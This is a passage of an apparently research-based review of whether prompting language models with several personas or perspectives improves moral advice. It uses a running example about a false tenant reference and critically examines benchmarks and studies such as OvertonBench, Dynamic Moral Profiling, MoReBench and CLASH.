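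| Topic | One model | Seven models | Seven models, weighted by reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child welfare | 70.9% | 46.1% | 40.8% |
| Housing | 46.0% | 22.9% | 26.6% |

When seven models were used instead of one, the leading policy's average vote fell from 5.6 to 4.5 out of seven on child welfare and from 4.5 to 3.4 on housing. Drops this large would be unlikely by chance. On child welfare, the same policy still won 32 of 35 runs. It offered families more support than standard practice did, so wide agreement on it may be reasonable. On housing, public housing won 23 of 25 runs with one model. With seven models, rent control won 15 of 35 runs, public housing won 12, deregulation won three, and five were tied.

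The experiment shows that a mixed panel disagrees more, but not that the assigned values cause the disagreement. Mistral-7B played the pragmatist on the mixed panel and chose public housing in 91% of runs. The same policy nearly always won when Mistral-7B played every role, so the pragmatist's votes may reflect the model's usual choice rather than its assigned values.

Three of the seven evaluators also shared one value, security, yet often behaved differently from one another. Sela takes this as evidence that model diversity works, but it is equally evidence that some of the disagreement had nothing to do with values. Low concentration can't show which reading is right, because seven evaluators choosing at random would average about 29%, higher than the mixed panel's 22.9% on housing.

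Other features of the design make the cause harder to isolate:

- Mistral-7B was the only single-model baseline, and another model might have produced less agreement.
- Sela matched models to values by counting relevant keywords in their earlier answers, so the mixed panel had models chosen for their parts.
- The champions' models changed too, so the two kinds of panel read different debates.
- No run asked a single stronger model to write all seven evaluations in one call.

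Testing every model with every value on the same debate text would separate the effect of the model from the effect of the value.

Sela also tried giving more weight to evaluators whose reasons fitted their assigned values. Claude Sonnet 4 read each evaluator's reasons and the definition of its value, but not its ranking, and scored the fit from 0 to 1. The system then multiplied the evaluator's points by that score. On child welfare, this reduced concentration, because the pragmatism and simplicity evaluators had low scores and mostly sided with the majority. On housing, it increased concentration, because the performance and risk-taking evaluators had the highest scores (0.95 and 0.86) and usually both chose deregulation. The weighting changed the winner in 19 of the 35 housing runs.

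Whether weighting helps therefore depends on which evaluators reason well. Weighting also gives a value less influence when a weaker model represents it, which is hard to justify morally. Sela's advice to report both weighted and unweighted results is sensible.

Letting the evaluators reconsider their votes worked no better. They switched to whichever policy nobody had criticised when they read everyone's criticisms, and none changed its vote in ten runs when they reread only their own reasons. These were small models, and larger ones may weigh objections better.

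### When agreement is artificial

Agreement among personas is evidence about the dilemma only if it results from their assigned values. Agreement that comes from their shared model or from the exchange itself is artificial consensus. Suppose 90% of a model's responses advise Dana not to lie, whatever the persona. Six separate calls will then all give that advice 53% of the time (0.9⁶), and she might mistake them for six independent judgements.

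Discussion can strengthen a shared leaning. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, seven models debated copies of themselves on 20 controversial topics. The conversations moved towards end points characteristic of the model rather than the topic. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* predicts a tipping point beyond which participants' tendency to conform turns their individual biases into a group bias.

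A simple model of group opinion gives another way to spot this. It assumes that each member's next opinion is a weighted average of everyone's current opinions:

xᵢ(t + 1) = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t),

where the weights wᵢⱼ are never negative and add up to 1. An average can't fall outside the range of the numbers that go into it. If three personas start at 2, 3 and 4 on a five-point scale, they can't all end at 5. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) reports that some model families break this rule. When that happens, something other than the personas' stated opinions has moved the group. It could be a new argument, but it could also be the model's own leaning.

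Giving a persona an adversarial role doesn't guarantee that it will disagree. *Can AI agents make law?* (2026) gave one of six personas, the Hegemon, such a role in drafting constitutions. The Hegemon voted against provisions 94% of the time when run on a Z.AI model but never on Mistral's, where it mostly agreed with the others. Vote counts alone wouldn't distinguish an opponent that was persuaded from one that never opposed anything.

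The two causes of artificial consensus need separate control runs. To detect a shared leaning, Dana can ask the question the same number of times without personas. If the answers are just as unanimous, the personas' agreement adds little evidence. To detect the effect of the debate, she can record each persona's answer beforehand, then compare the final answers with those of personas that were asked again without reading the debate. *Can AI agents make law?* applies a similar check to content by drafting one constitution from the initial proposals alone and another from the debate.

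These runs may not show whether the personas gave the default answer because their values support it or because the model defaults to it regardless. Reasons that fit those values don't settle the question, since a model can choose its default answer first and justify it afterwards.

A better test is to change a fact that matters to only one of the values. Dana could say that the landlord has several empty flats, that nobody else has applied, and that Luis can now easily afford the rent. This gives the utilitarian much less reason to object to the lie but doesn't affect the deontologist's objection. If only the utilitarian changes its advice over repeated runs, the original agreement probably depended on the assigned values. If neither changes, artificial consensus is more likely. If both change, the deontologist isn't following its principle.

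## How the range of views compares with real human disagreement

Disagreement among personas, like agreement, can be artificial, because a model can invent views that nobody holds or word one view in several ways. To learn what people disagree about in cases like hers, Dana has to compare the personas' answers with those of real people.

### Coverage and validity

Wu and Bodhwani define two measures for this comparison. Coverage is the share of people's views that the model found, and validity is the share of the model's views that people hold:

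coverage = human-held views found / all human-held views

validity = human-held views found / all views generated

Suppose interviews with tenants and landlords turn up five views on Dana's case:

1. She should say that Luis always paid.
2. She should report the missed rent.
3. She should report it and explain that he had lost his job.
4. She should decline to give a reference.
5. She should praise his character and leave the rent out.

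Her personas generate six views, three of which match the first three on the list. Coverage is 60% (3/5) and validity is 50% (3/6). If she runs more personas and gets six further views, only one of which matches a new item on the list, coverage rises to 80% (4/5) but validity falls to 33% (4/12). Reporting only coverage would reward her for producing more text.

Both measures depend on how the views are counted. If two of the three unmatched views are the same idea in different words, the personas generated only five distinct views and validity is 3/5. Wu and Bodhwani therefore recommend removing duplicates first. Using a model to remove them is risky because *PERSPECTRA* (2026), a benchmark built from online debates, found that models overestimate the number of viewpoints.

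Validity also depends on whom the researcher interviewed. If no interviewee mentioned an argument, it lowers validity equally whether it is good or silly, so validity is a poor measure for Dana if she only wants more considerations to think about.

One group of people wouldn't fully cover another group's ideas, so 100% coverage isn't a fair target for models. Yang, Wenger and So (2026), in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, measured this limit on creative tasks, such as thinking of unusual uses for everyday objects. They counted a person's idea as covered if a model produced one close enough in meaning. On the everyday-objects task, a second group of people covered 89% of the first group's ideas. Five small open models covered 21% on average at a temperature of 0.3 and 50% at a temperature of 1. The share of the models' ideas that fell within the human range dropped from 97% to 92%,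 still slightly above the second group's 90%. For these tasks, a higher temperature therefore found more human ideas with only a small drop in the share within the human range, but the results may differ for moral questions.

*DOCKET* (2026) makes a similar comparison using personas. Models commented on proposed US regulations as seven personas, including a labour group, an industry group and a law firm, and the benchmark compared their claims with those in people's comments. The models mostly raised procedural points and asked for modifications, with or without personas. The law-firm persona tended to make more claims than the individual-citizen persona, which gave it more influence on the pooled results. Dana could avoid this by asking every persona for the same number of points.

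### Verdicts on everyday dilemmas

In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026) tested whether models and personas reproduce people's moral disagreements. Their final dataset has 1,618 personal conflicts from the same Reddit forum that van Nuenen and Sachdeva used, with 32 human judgements per conflict (51,776 in total). Each judgement consists of a verdict (acceptable or unacceptable) and the commenter's reasons.

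The models' training data may have included the forum, so the researchers used GPT-4o-mini to rewrite each post in neutral language. They kept only the 7.2% of posts that the model no longer identified as coming from the forum. The rewriting also removed a bias towards the narrator. With the original posts, the models' verdicts were much further from the commenters' when over 90% of commenters condemned the narrator than when over 90% supported them. With the rewritten posts, the two gaps were almost equal.

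Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* that models covered fewer of a crowd's opinions when the prompt revealed what the user believed. Dana should therefore describe her case in the third person and leave out her own opinion.

Russo and colleagues asked for as many model verdicts on each dilemma as there were human ones. They then calculated the gap between the two shares of "acceptable" verdicts:

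gap = |share among people − share among model answers|.

If 18 of 32 commenters found the behaviour acceptable and a model found it acceptable all 32 times, the gap would be 1 − 0.56, or 0.44.

The researchers compared ten models without personas, two kinds of demographic persona and a "council" that drew each verdict from one of the ten models. The first kind of persona had an age and gender drawn from those forum users reported. The second had scores for age, gender and political leaning, which they inferred from the other forums each commenter used. The table shows the average gap for some of these methods.

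| Method | Temperature 0 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Council of ten models | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| o1 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Personas with inferred scores | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Personas with age and gender | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.41 | 0.29 |

At a temperature of 1, the personas did slightly but significantly worse than the GPT models without a persona. The paper doesn't say which model played the personas, so the difference may not be due to the personas alone. The result is unsurprising, because age and gender rarely bear on who was at fault in a quarrel. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026) cites several studies in which demographic prompts sometimes improved agreement with people and sometimes reduced it.

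Raising the temperature helped more than the personas did. It cut GPT-4o-mini's gap by 0.09, simply because the model stopped giving the same verdict every time. The council probably did best for a similar reason. If six models always judge an action acceptable and four always judge it unacceptable, sampling from all ten gives a 60–40 split, even though no single model's verdict varies.

The average gap is hard to interpret without a baseline. The dilemmas range almost evenly from ones that split commenters in half to ones on which they all agreed. A method that always split its verdicts 50–50 would therefore have an average gap of about 0.25, and so would one that always gave the commenters' majority verdict. GPT-4o-mini's average gap was no smaller than either of these.

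The models' judgments were close to people's when at least 90% of commenters agreed, and the gap grew as agreement fell. On the most divided dilemmas, the gap was about 0.34 for the GPT models and 0.30 for the council. Always answering with a 50–50 split would have given a gap of about 0.05, and always giving the majority verdict would have given about 0.45. So the GPT models usually took one side on dilemmas that had divided people almost equally.

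The paper's two versions differ on which side most commenters took. The 2026 version reports that 63% of comments blamed the narrator and 27% did not, whereas an earlier version by Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) reverses these figures. They add up to only 90%, although the researchers kept only those two verdicts. The gap is an absolute difference, so a labelling error in the text wouldn't affect it. Such an error would matter for describing which way the models lean, which the earlier version reports is usually towards "acceptable" on divided dilemmas.

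### Building personas from people's reasons

Russo and colleagues also compared the values in people's and models' written reasons. They used a language model to pick out 3,783 expressions of value, then reduced these to 60 values with the help of more models and five annotators. The models' ten most common values made up 81.6% of their mentions, while people's ten most common made up 35.2% of theirs. Nine values were on both lists. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's.

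Within a single dilemma, the difference was smaller. The average Shannon entropy of the values, scaled from 0 to 1, was 0.46 for models and 0.57 for people.

To narrow both gaps, the researchers developed Dynamic Moral Profiling, which works in five steps:

1. Count how often each of the 60 values appears in people's reasons across all the dilemmas.
2. Adjust these shares for each topic. The method uses a Dirichlet distribution, which generates sets of shares that add up to 1. A setting, α, controls how closely each topic follows the overall shares.
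3. For each dilemma, draw as many value profiles from its topic's shares as there are human judgements. A profile might consist of three values with weights that add up to 1.
4. Put each profile in a separate prompt, and tell the model to base its judgement entirely on those weights.
5. Collect the verdicts and reasons and compare them with people's.

In Dana's case, one profile might give integrity a weight of 0.5, friendship 0.3 and stability 0.2. Another might put most of the weight on compassion. Neither profile contains a verdict, so the model still has to decide what integrity or compassion requires.

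The method cut the average gap from the council's 22 percentage points to 8. The paper calls this 64.3% reduction an improvement in alignment. The entropy of the values rose by 13.1%, from 0.46 to 0.52, about halfway to the human figure. The share of mentions going to the ten most common values fell from 81.6% to 51.3%.

These results probably overstate how well the method works by a little. The researchers calculated the value shares from reasons given for the same dilemmas they tested. They also appear to have chosen α using those dilemmas, and the average gap varied with α, from 8 points at α = 10 to 14 at α = 50 and 18 at α = 1. On 300 new dilemmas, which give a fairer estimate, the gap fell from 24 points to 11, a reduction of 54.2%.

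The paper reports a gap of only 5 points on the most divided dilemmas, which looks too small. Even if the model's underlying probabilities were exactly right, 32 independent answers to an evenly divided question would miss the human share by about 7 points on average by chance alone.

Dynamic Moral Profiling counts as a persona method if a persona can be a moral outlook, since its prompt opens by telling the model that it is a moral evaluator "with a personalized moral profile". The method leaves out age, gender and biography, and it takes the outlooks from data on what people say instead of from a researcher's or a model's guess. The result fits earlier evidence that stated values change a model's answers more than demographic details do. However, the comparison with demographic personas is uneven, because only the profiles used people's reasons for their verdicts.

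The method also builds each profile from values drawn according to how common they are, not from an individual commenter, so it can combine values that no real person would hold together. This matters little for predicting the overall split of verdicts, but it would be a problem for studying how a particular kind of person reasons.

It is also unclear whether the profiles work by making a model reason from more human values or simply by disturbing its default verdict. When the researchers drew profiles in the same way from six broad moral foundations instead of 60 values, the results didn't improve on the council's. That counts against the second explanation, although broad labels such as "care" may just disturb the default less. Shuffling the human frequencies among the 60 values would be a better control. Similar verdicts also don't guarantee similar thinking, since *Human-like moral judgments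 conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* found that models can match people's moral judgements while attributing different motives to the person they are judging.

Because most users see one reply rather than 32, the researchers made a version that merges several profiles into a single explanation. One hundred people each compared it with an ordinary reply on five dilemmas. They rated the merged reply as reflecting more perspectives (4.46 against 4.11 on a seven-point scale) but about equally useful, and preferred it in 51.6% of comparisons. The researchers call this preference statistically significant, but in 500 comparisons, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about half the time.

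### Whether people find their own view in an answer

Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, took a more direct approach by asking people whether a model's answer represented their view. Of the 60 questions in their benchmark, OvertonBench, 15 concern US politics and 45 concern values and everyday life, such as whether it is important to be honest. The 1,208 participants were representative of the US population in age, gender, ethnicity and political party.

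Each participant answered three questions. For each one, they:

- wrote a short statement of their own view;
- rated how well the answers of eight models represented it, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (fully);
- voted on at least ten other participants' statements.

An algorithm then grouped the participants who had voted alike, and each group counted as one viewpoint. An answer covers a viewpoint if that group rates the answer at least 4 on average. The model's score is its coverage averaged over all questions. A small group counts as much as a large one, though the researchers also report a version weighted by group size.

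For example, the question on gun control produced six viewpoints. About 61% of participants wanted stricter laws, and about 5% wanted regulation that respected the right to own guns. OpenAI's o4-mini covered only these two, so it scored 0.33 (2/6) without weighting and 0.66 when each viewpoint was weighted by the share of participants who held it. The other seven models covered none of the six.

Adjusted for question difficulty, the models' scores ranged from 0.35 (Gemma 3 27B) to 0.42 (DeepSeek V3), though the abstract gives the top score as 0.41. A model that covered only one viewpoint per question would score 0.17. The rankings depended on the subject. On the political questions, o4-mini came first and DeepSeek V3 last, but on the others DeepSeek V3 came first and o4-mini second to last.

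These were default answers, so they don't show what persona or polyphonic prompts would achieve. They do suggest that combining models could help. When the researchers counted a viewpoint as covered if any of the eight models had covered it, the score rose to 0.69. Part of that gain may come from having eight attempts rather than eight different models. Researchers could test this by comparing the result with eight answers from one model, or from eight personas on that model.

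The scores are also low partly because the measure is demanding. About 60 people answered each question, and the algorithm divided those asked about dismissing government workers into 19 viewpoints of roughly three people each. Participants approved of 85% of the statements from their own group, but also of 49% of those from other groups, so some viewpoints overlap. People may also give an answer a low rating because it includes the opposite view, even if it states their own fairly. The researchers had no balanced human-written answer for comparison, so nobody knows how close to 1 an excellent answer could get. OvertonBench also measures coverage but not validity, so it does not directly penalize an answer for including views that nobody holds.

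Because human studies are expensive, Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested whether Gemini 2.5 Pro could predict the participants' ratings on the political questions. They report a rank correlation of 0.88 between the models' human and predicted scores. But in each run they replaced the ratings of only one model and kept the human ratings for the other seven, which makes a high correlation likely. Ranking all eight models by the predicted scores printed in the paper gives a correlation of only about 0.26 with the human ranking. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked second to last in the human ratings but first in Gemini's predictions. The automated version may still help with a first selection, but small differences in its scores mean little.

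### Training a model to give several viewpoints

Developers can also train a model to present several views without being asked. In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) trained small models to list named perspectives and then summarise them. This is a form of polyphonic output, since each item starts by naming whose perspective it is.

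Each response earned up to 1.5 points for covering a set of reference views, up to 0.3 for the share of its views that were distinct, and up to 0.2 for its format. A separate language model matched each generated view to at most one reference view, so a vague sentence couldn't count several times.

With a small reward for distinctness, response length levelled off during training, and the share of perspectives that were distinct rose from about 91% to 98% on questions with five reference views. Responses trained without the reward kept getting longer while coverage stayed about the same.

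The table compares the trained model with models that were explicitly asked for several perspectives. The first score, out of 100, measures how well the answers match the reference views in the researchers' own test. The second measures coverage on an adjusted version of OvertonBench, as judged by Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Model | Own test | Adjusted OvertonBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, prompted | 27.3 | 0.337 |
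| Qwen3-8B, trained | 47.2 | 0.428 |
| GPT-5.4, prompted | 39.2 | 0.441 |

Training clearly improved the small model on both tests. The trained model beat GPT-5.4 on the kind of material it had trained on, but not on the outside benchmark. For someone like Dana, asking a stronger model for several perspectives would work about as well, and she could change the perspectives whenever she liked. Training makes more sense for a company whose users won't think to ask for several perspectives.

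ChatGPT wrote the reference views that Fu and colleagues call human, and people checked them afterwards. In the researchers' own test, the trained model therefore learned to cover another model's account of what people think. If that account leaves out a minority's views, the reward does not count them either. The reward also did not include validity, so although its distinctness term discourages repetition, it does not penalize an invented view that differs from the rest.

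### Steering with coherent examples

Another approach keeps the persona but adds examples of how it would answer. Good examples normally require survey data from the group the persona represents. Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, had a model produce the examples without any human answers.

Suppose the persona is someone from Turkey. The method starts with a list of survey questions and gives each one a random answer. It then changes the answers one at a time, mostly keeping changes that make the set more coherent, meaning the model can better predict each answer from the others. After many changes, it puts the questions and answers into the prompt as examples, followed by a new question.

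With Llama 3.1 70B, the generated examples worked about as well as real survey answers. On questions from an international survey, the model chose the most common answer in the persona's country 71.7% of the time with generated examples and 71.2% with real ones. On a US survey, where the personas were Democrats, Republicans and independents, the figures were 81.9% and 81.0%. Both kinds of example did much better than the persona prompt alone.

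To test whether coherence was responsible, the researchers made the generated answers less coherent while keeping the same number correct. Accuracy fell by about eight points on both surveys, which erased the entire gain over a persona prompt with no examples on the international survey.

The method was less reliable for groups the model had less information about. It didn't significantly improve the results for Nigeria or Russia, and it made those for Brazil worse. The researchers then added four real answers for Nigeria, on the questions where the model's predictions were least certain, and accuracy rose by more than 30 points to 70%. With four real answers to randomly chosen questions, accuracy was 42%. These tests used a single random seed, so the exact gain is uncertain, but a few well-chosen human answers may improve accuracy more than a longer persona description.

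This is evidence of better steering, but not of a wider range of views. On both surveys, the correct answer was the one chosen by the largest number of the group's members. A Nigerian persona that always gave the most common Nigerian answer would score 100% while leaving out every Nigerian who disagreed. On the OvertonBench questions, too, the researchers measured how well an answer represented one political group at a time and didn't calculate coverage.

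Maximising coherence could even worsen that omission, since simulated partisans and philosophers already tend to be too consistent. In the US survey, the examples improved the answers for Democrats and Republicans but not significantly for independents, whose opinions may follow a less regular pattern. To represent disagreement within a group, a researcher would need several sets of examples, each based on a different member's answers.

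## Whether more perspectives make the moral reasoning better

A panel of personas could cover every view that tenants and landlords hold about Dana's case and still give her bad advice, because the range of views it includes does not determine how well it reasons with them. Better reasoning can mean several things. The panel's answer might include relevant considerations that a single answer misses, such as the applicant who would lose the flat to Luis. It might weigh considerations coherently, so that its advice follows from its reasons. Each persona's reasoning might be faithful to its own theory. Or the answer might help Dana to think, which depends on her as well as on the text.

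Researchers have most often tested faithfulness, usually by checking whether a persona's verdicts or value words fit its assigned outlook. One experiment measured how an AI persona affected people's arguments in a group. The ADEPT debates had no single-prompt answer for comparison. None of these studies had experts score a panel and a single answer on the same dilemmas, so most of the evidence on noticing and weighing comes from models answering alone.

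*ProMoral-Bench* (2026) compares ways of prompting on moral tasks. Giving GPT-4.1 the role of a "typical reasonable adult" instead of an implied expert cut its accuracy on the ETHICS benchmark by 0.75 percentage points. The change is tiny and the persona is bland, and ETHICS checks answers against fixed labels without grading the reasons.

### Scoring the reasons instead of the verdict

The main instrument for grading reasons is *MoReBench* (2025), by Chiu, Lee and colleagues. It has 1,000 scenarios. In some, a person wants advice, for instance on whether to eat an unappealing meal that a friend has cooked. In others, an AI must act by itself, such as a research agent that could bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children. The researchers recruited 53 experts in moral philosophy, who wrote at least 20 criteria per scenario for what good reasoning should include or avoid.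 A second expert reviewed each set. The 23,018 criteria fall into five dimensions:

| Dimension | What the criteria ask for | Share of criteria | Satisfied on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying | Relevant considerations and assumptions | 38.6% | 52.7% |
| Clear process | Systematic, well-supported steps | 13.1% | 53.6% |
| Logical process | Justified trade-offs between considerations | 24.2% | 47.9% |
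| Helpful outcome | Available actions and their implications | 16.1% | 50.1% |
| Harmless outcome | No illegal or harmful advice | 7.9% | 81.1% |

The last column averages 14 models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. It grades their thinking traces, the working that a reasoning model writes before its reply. (The paper's text gives lower averages, but these match its figures for the individual models.)

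Each criterion has a weight p from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important). Let c be 1 if the reasoning includes a desirable feature or avoids an undesirable one, and 0 otherwise. The score is then

s = 100 × Σⱼ |pⱼ| cⱼ / Σⱼ |pⱼ|.

Suppose a rubric for Dana's case has three criteria: mentioning the landlord's interest in the truth (+3), mentioning the rival applicant (+2), and suggesting that she forge a bank statement (−3). A reply that mentions only the landlord and doesn't suggest forgery earns 3 points for each, or 6 out of 8, which gives a score of 75. The formula printed in the paper gives scores from −1 to 1, but the calculation here matches the scale described in the paper's text.

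More voices could plausibly raise a model's score for identifying considerations, but they wouldn't necessarily raise its other scores. Claude Opus 4.1 satisfied 52.8% of the criteria for identifying considerations but only 32.3% of those for a helpful outcome. Chiu and colleagues found that Claude models often analysed a dilemma in a detached way and recommended a "nuanced compromise" without concrete steps. A panel that listed six positions without recommending what to do would have the same problem.

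The rubrics don't seem to favour one conclusion. For 30 cases, experts wrote high-quality analyses of about 500 words defending opposite conclusions, and the two sets averaged scores of 0.53 and 0.55. These scores are also a rough human benchmark. The expert analyses satisfied about half of the rubric by weight if the scores are on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 77% if they are on the printed formula's scale. Either way, a good analysis can leave out a good deal of the rubric.

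Length complicates any comparison with a panel, because a longer reply has more chances to satisfy the criteria. The benchmark therefore has a second score, which divides the average score by the average length in thousands of characters. Suppose a single answer of 1,000 characters scores 60 and a panel's reply of 4,000 characters scores 80. On the second score, the single answer still gets 60 but the panel gets 20. Neither score measures whether the extra considerations are worth Dana's time.

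A separate set of 150 scenarios tests reasoning within an assigned ethical theory, using criteria that experts wrote for that theory alone. This is close to a test of personas based on ethical theories. The models averaged 65.9 for Kantian deontology, 64.8 for act utilitarianism, 58.0 for Aristotelian virtue ethics and 56.7 for contractarianism, which derives morality from rules that self-interested people would agree to. The fifth theory, contractualism, holds that an act is wrong if it violates principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Scores for it ranged from 41.3 to 72.0.

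Differences between models on one theory are more informative than differences between theories, which may partly reflect stricter criteria for some theories. On virtue ethics, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 27.9 and Qwen3-235B scored 74.7, although the traces from closed models such as Gemini are usually summaries and may omit steps. If the utilitarian on Dana's panel reasons well and the virtue ethicist reasons poorly, she could easily blame virtue ethics for the persona's poor reasoning.

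### A dispute over the rubrics

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that these scores make models look worse than they are. They asked models to write a rubric for each case, as the experts had done, and measured how much of the expert rubric's content the model's rubric covered. The table compares this coverage with the score for an ordinary written analysis of the same 100 cases.

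| Model | Written analysis | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9 | 89.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2 | 88.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9 | 83.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 54.1 | 85.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54.4 | 81.2 |

So models can list many considerations that they leave out of an essay. The rubrics needed no personas, so Dana could simply ask what a good answer to her question would have to consider. A panel should have to do better than that list before anyone credits the personas. The figures are open to some doubt, though, because Llama 3.2 3B is a very small model, and its score of 81.2 suggests that a fairly generic checklist can earn most of the marks.

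Across 11 models and 100 cases, Zhu and Lazar counted 5,748 points found only in a model's rubric and 2,542 found only in the expert's. Most of the difference comes from points about how to reason, such as framing the dilemma fairly or admitting uncertainty. On the substance of a case, meaning consequences, duties and the obligations of a role, the totals were close, at 1,448 for models and 1,330 for experts. The experts more often raised effects on careers, institutions and relationships.

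Their last argument concerns the wording of the criteria. The benchmark's own instructions require each criterion to describe what most good answers would include, without tying it to one line of argument. GPT-5.4 flagged 44% of 11,450 criteria as breaking this rule and rewrote them, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the changes. Under the revised criteria, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

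That is good evidence that narrow wording lowered the models' scores. It is weaker evidence that they reason well, since loosening the criteria would raise almost anyone's score. Gemma 3 4B, another very small model, scored within a point of GPT-5.4 both before and after the rewrite. This is probably at least partly because the rubrics detect standard considerations but don't measure how well an answer combines them, though small models may reason about as well as larger ones on these cases. Zhu and Lazar accept that rubrics can't test whether an argument is logically coherent. Scoring the experts' deliberately poor analyses against the new criteria would help show whether the criteria still separate good reasoning from bad.

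A rubric score is therefore best treated as a measure of coverage. Unlike Overton coverage, it counts considerations that experts think matter, even if no group holds the corresponding view.

### Judging from a character's values

A persona can notice the right considerations and still draw the wrong conclusion from its values. *CLASH* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) tested for this with 345 long, high-stakes dilemmas from medicine, business, journalism and politics. Each dilemma had 11 descriptions of a "Character A" (3,795 in total), which explained the character's values but didn't give their gender or ethnicity. Models had to decide whether the character would find a particular action acceptable, answering "yes", "no" or "ambiguous".

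| Character | Correct answer | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feels the pull of two values but puts one first | Yes or no | 95.4% | 95.2% |
| Is torn equally between two values | Ambiguous | 24.1% | 51.0% |
| Used to favour one value and is now torn: past view | Yes or no | 97.5% | 98.6% |
| The same character: present view | Ambiguous | 59.9% | 51.3% |

Two people who knew nothing about the research were right 92.8% of the time on a sample of 50 dilemmas. No model was right more than 63% of the time on the characters who were equally torn. GPT-5 and Claude acted well on a character's clear priority but often invented one when the character had none.

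The paper also concludes that models struggle when a character's values change, because accuracy fell by an average of 43 points between the past and present views. But the correct answer for the present view was always "ambiguous", so a tendency to avoid that answer may explain much of the fall.

Adding more personas won't fix this problem. Single-minded characters can disagree with one another, but none of them feels both sides of the conflict. Dana might feel both, since she wants to help Luis but doesn't want to deceive anyone. If she asks for a persona who shares her doubts, she should say that "I can't decide" is an acceptable answer.

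The wording of the question may also matter, because models did worse when it used a first-person perspective than when it asked about Character A as a third party. Most persona prompts begin with "You are", so a third-person question such as "What would this landlord conclude?" is worth trying.

### Exchanges inside a model's reasoning

Reasoning models may produce something like a panel without being told to. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) examined traces from DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B on 8,262 problems, including maths, science and logic. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to look for conversational features, such as a shift to another perspective or a conflict between two. After adjusting for length, the share of traces with a shift of perspective was 21 percentage points higher for DeepSeek-R1 than for DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary chat model with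 the same base. The difference between QwQ-32B and its counterpart was 38 points.

Gemini also divided the traces into voices, and in one chemistry problem it identified five, including a sceptical checker. On transcripts of human debates with the speakers' names removed, its estimates of the number of speakers correlated well with the true number (0.86). This is evidence that Gemini can count speakers in a human debate, but it doesn't show that a model's reasoning contains separate speakers.

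The best evidence comes from an intervention on a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1. The researchers found an internal feature that is active on words like "Oh!" when one speaker reacts to another. They varied its strength while the model played Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Strengthening the feature raised accuracy on 1,024 puzzles from 27.1% to 54.8%, and weakening it lowered accuracy to 23.8%.

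The intervention also led the model to check its results about six more times per puzzle, so some of the gain may come from catching errors rather than from having several perspectives. In the researchers' statistical analysis, checking and similar strategies account for about a fifth of the effect. The analysis can't rule out effects from other changes that came with the stronger feature.

They also trained small models on the puzzle. After 40 training steps, Qwen models that had first learned from dialogues between characters solved 38%, compared with 28% for models that had learned from single-voice solutions to the same problems. In a Llama model, the figures after 150 steps were 40% with dialogues and 18% with single-voice solutions. A conversational format can therefore help a model learn, at least on this kind of task.

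In *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?*, Herrmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) looked for roles in a model's internal activity instead of its text. For each of eight roles, such as planner, explorer and verifier, they compared the model's activity under a prompt that encouraged the role with its activity under one that discouraged it. They took the difference as the direction for that role, then tracked how strongly each direction was present while four open models answered multiple-choice questions.

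The resulting patterns predicted whether an answer would be correct, but eight random directions predicted it about as well, so the prediction can't be credited to the roles. The researchers describe the link as correlational, since the patterns may reflect the reasoning without affecting it. When they strengthened or weakened selected roles at particular points, accuracy rose by 0.8 to 4.4 points in three models and fell from 53.0% to 38.5% in the fourth. With 504 questions per model and no significance tests, the smaller gains could easily be due to chance.

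### Why gains on checkable problems may not carry over

Neither of these studies used moral dilemmas. In Countdown, anyone can check a proposed solution by doing the arithmetic, so extra attempts help even if most are wrong. If each independent attempt has a 20% chance of success, at least one of five succeeds 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵), and checking the arithmetic identifies it. Five pieces of advice for Dana may also include a good one, but no calculation will identify it, so the choice depends on her or on the model's own leaning.

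The kind of exchange that training favours also depends on the reward. Rewarding correct arithmetic favours exchanges that expose mistakes, but rewarding answers that people like could just as well favour exchanges that end in a pleasant compromise.

There is some direct evidence of a gap between moral reasoning and reasoning in areas such as maths. Models' scores on *MoReBench* had almost no correlation with their scores in maths, coding, general knowledge or user preference (−0.25 to 0.22), although the study tested too few models to rule out a moderate link. In *CLASH*, successful reasoning contained less checking and less working backwards from a goal than unsuccessful reasoning, whereas both habits help in maths. This comparison is also correlational, and harder cases may have prompted more checking.

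Unsuccessful reasoning in that study also tended to commit to one side too early. A persona that raises an objection before the model settles on an answer might prevent this, though the study didn't test that. This possibility is the most promising reason to expect polyphonic prompting to help.

Moral questions include facts that someone can check. Dana can find out whether a false reference would expose her to legal action, and how many applicants there are. An exchange that corrects a persona's factual mistake can improve the advice, much as it can improve the answer to an arithmetic problem.

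### Effects on people's reasoning

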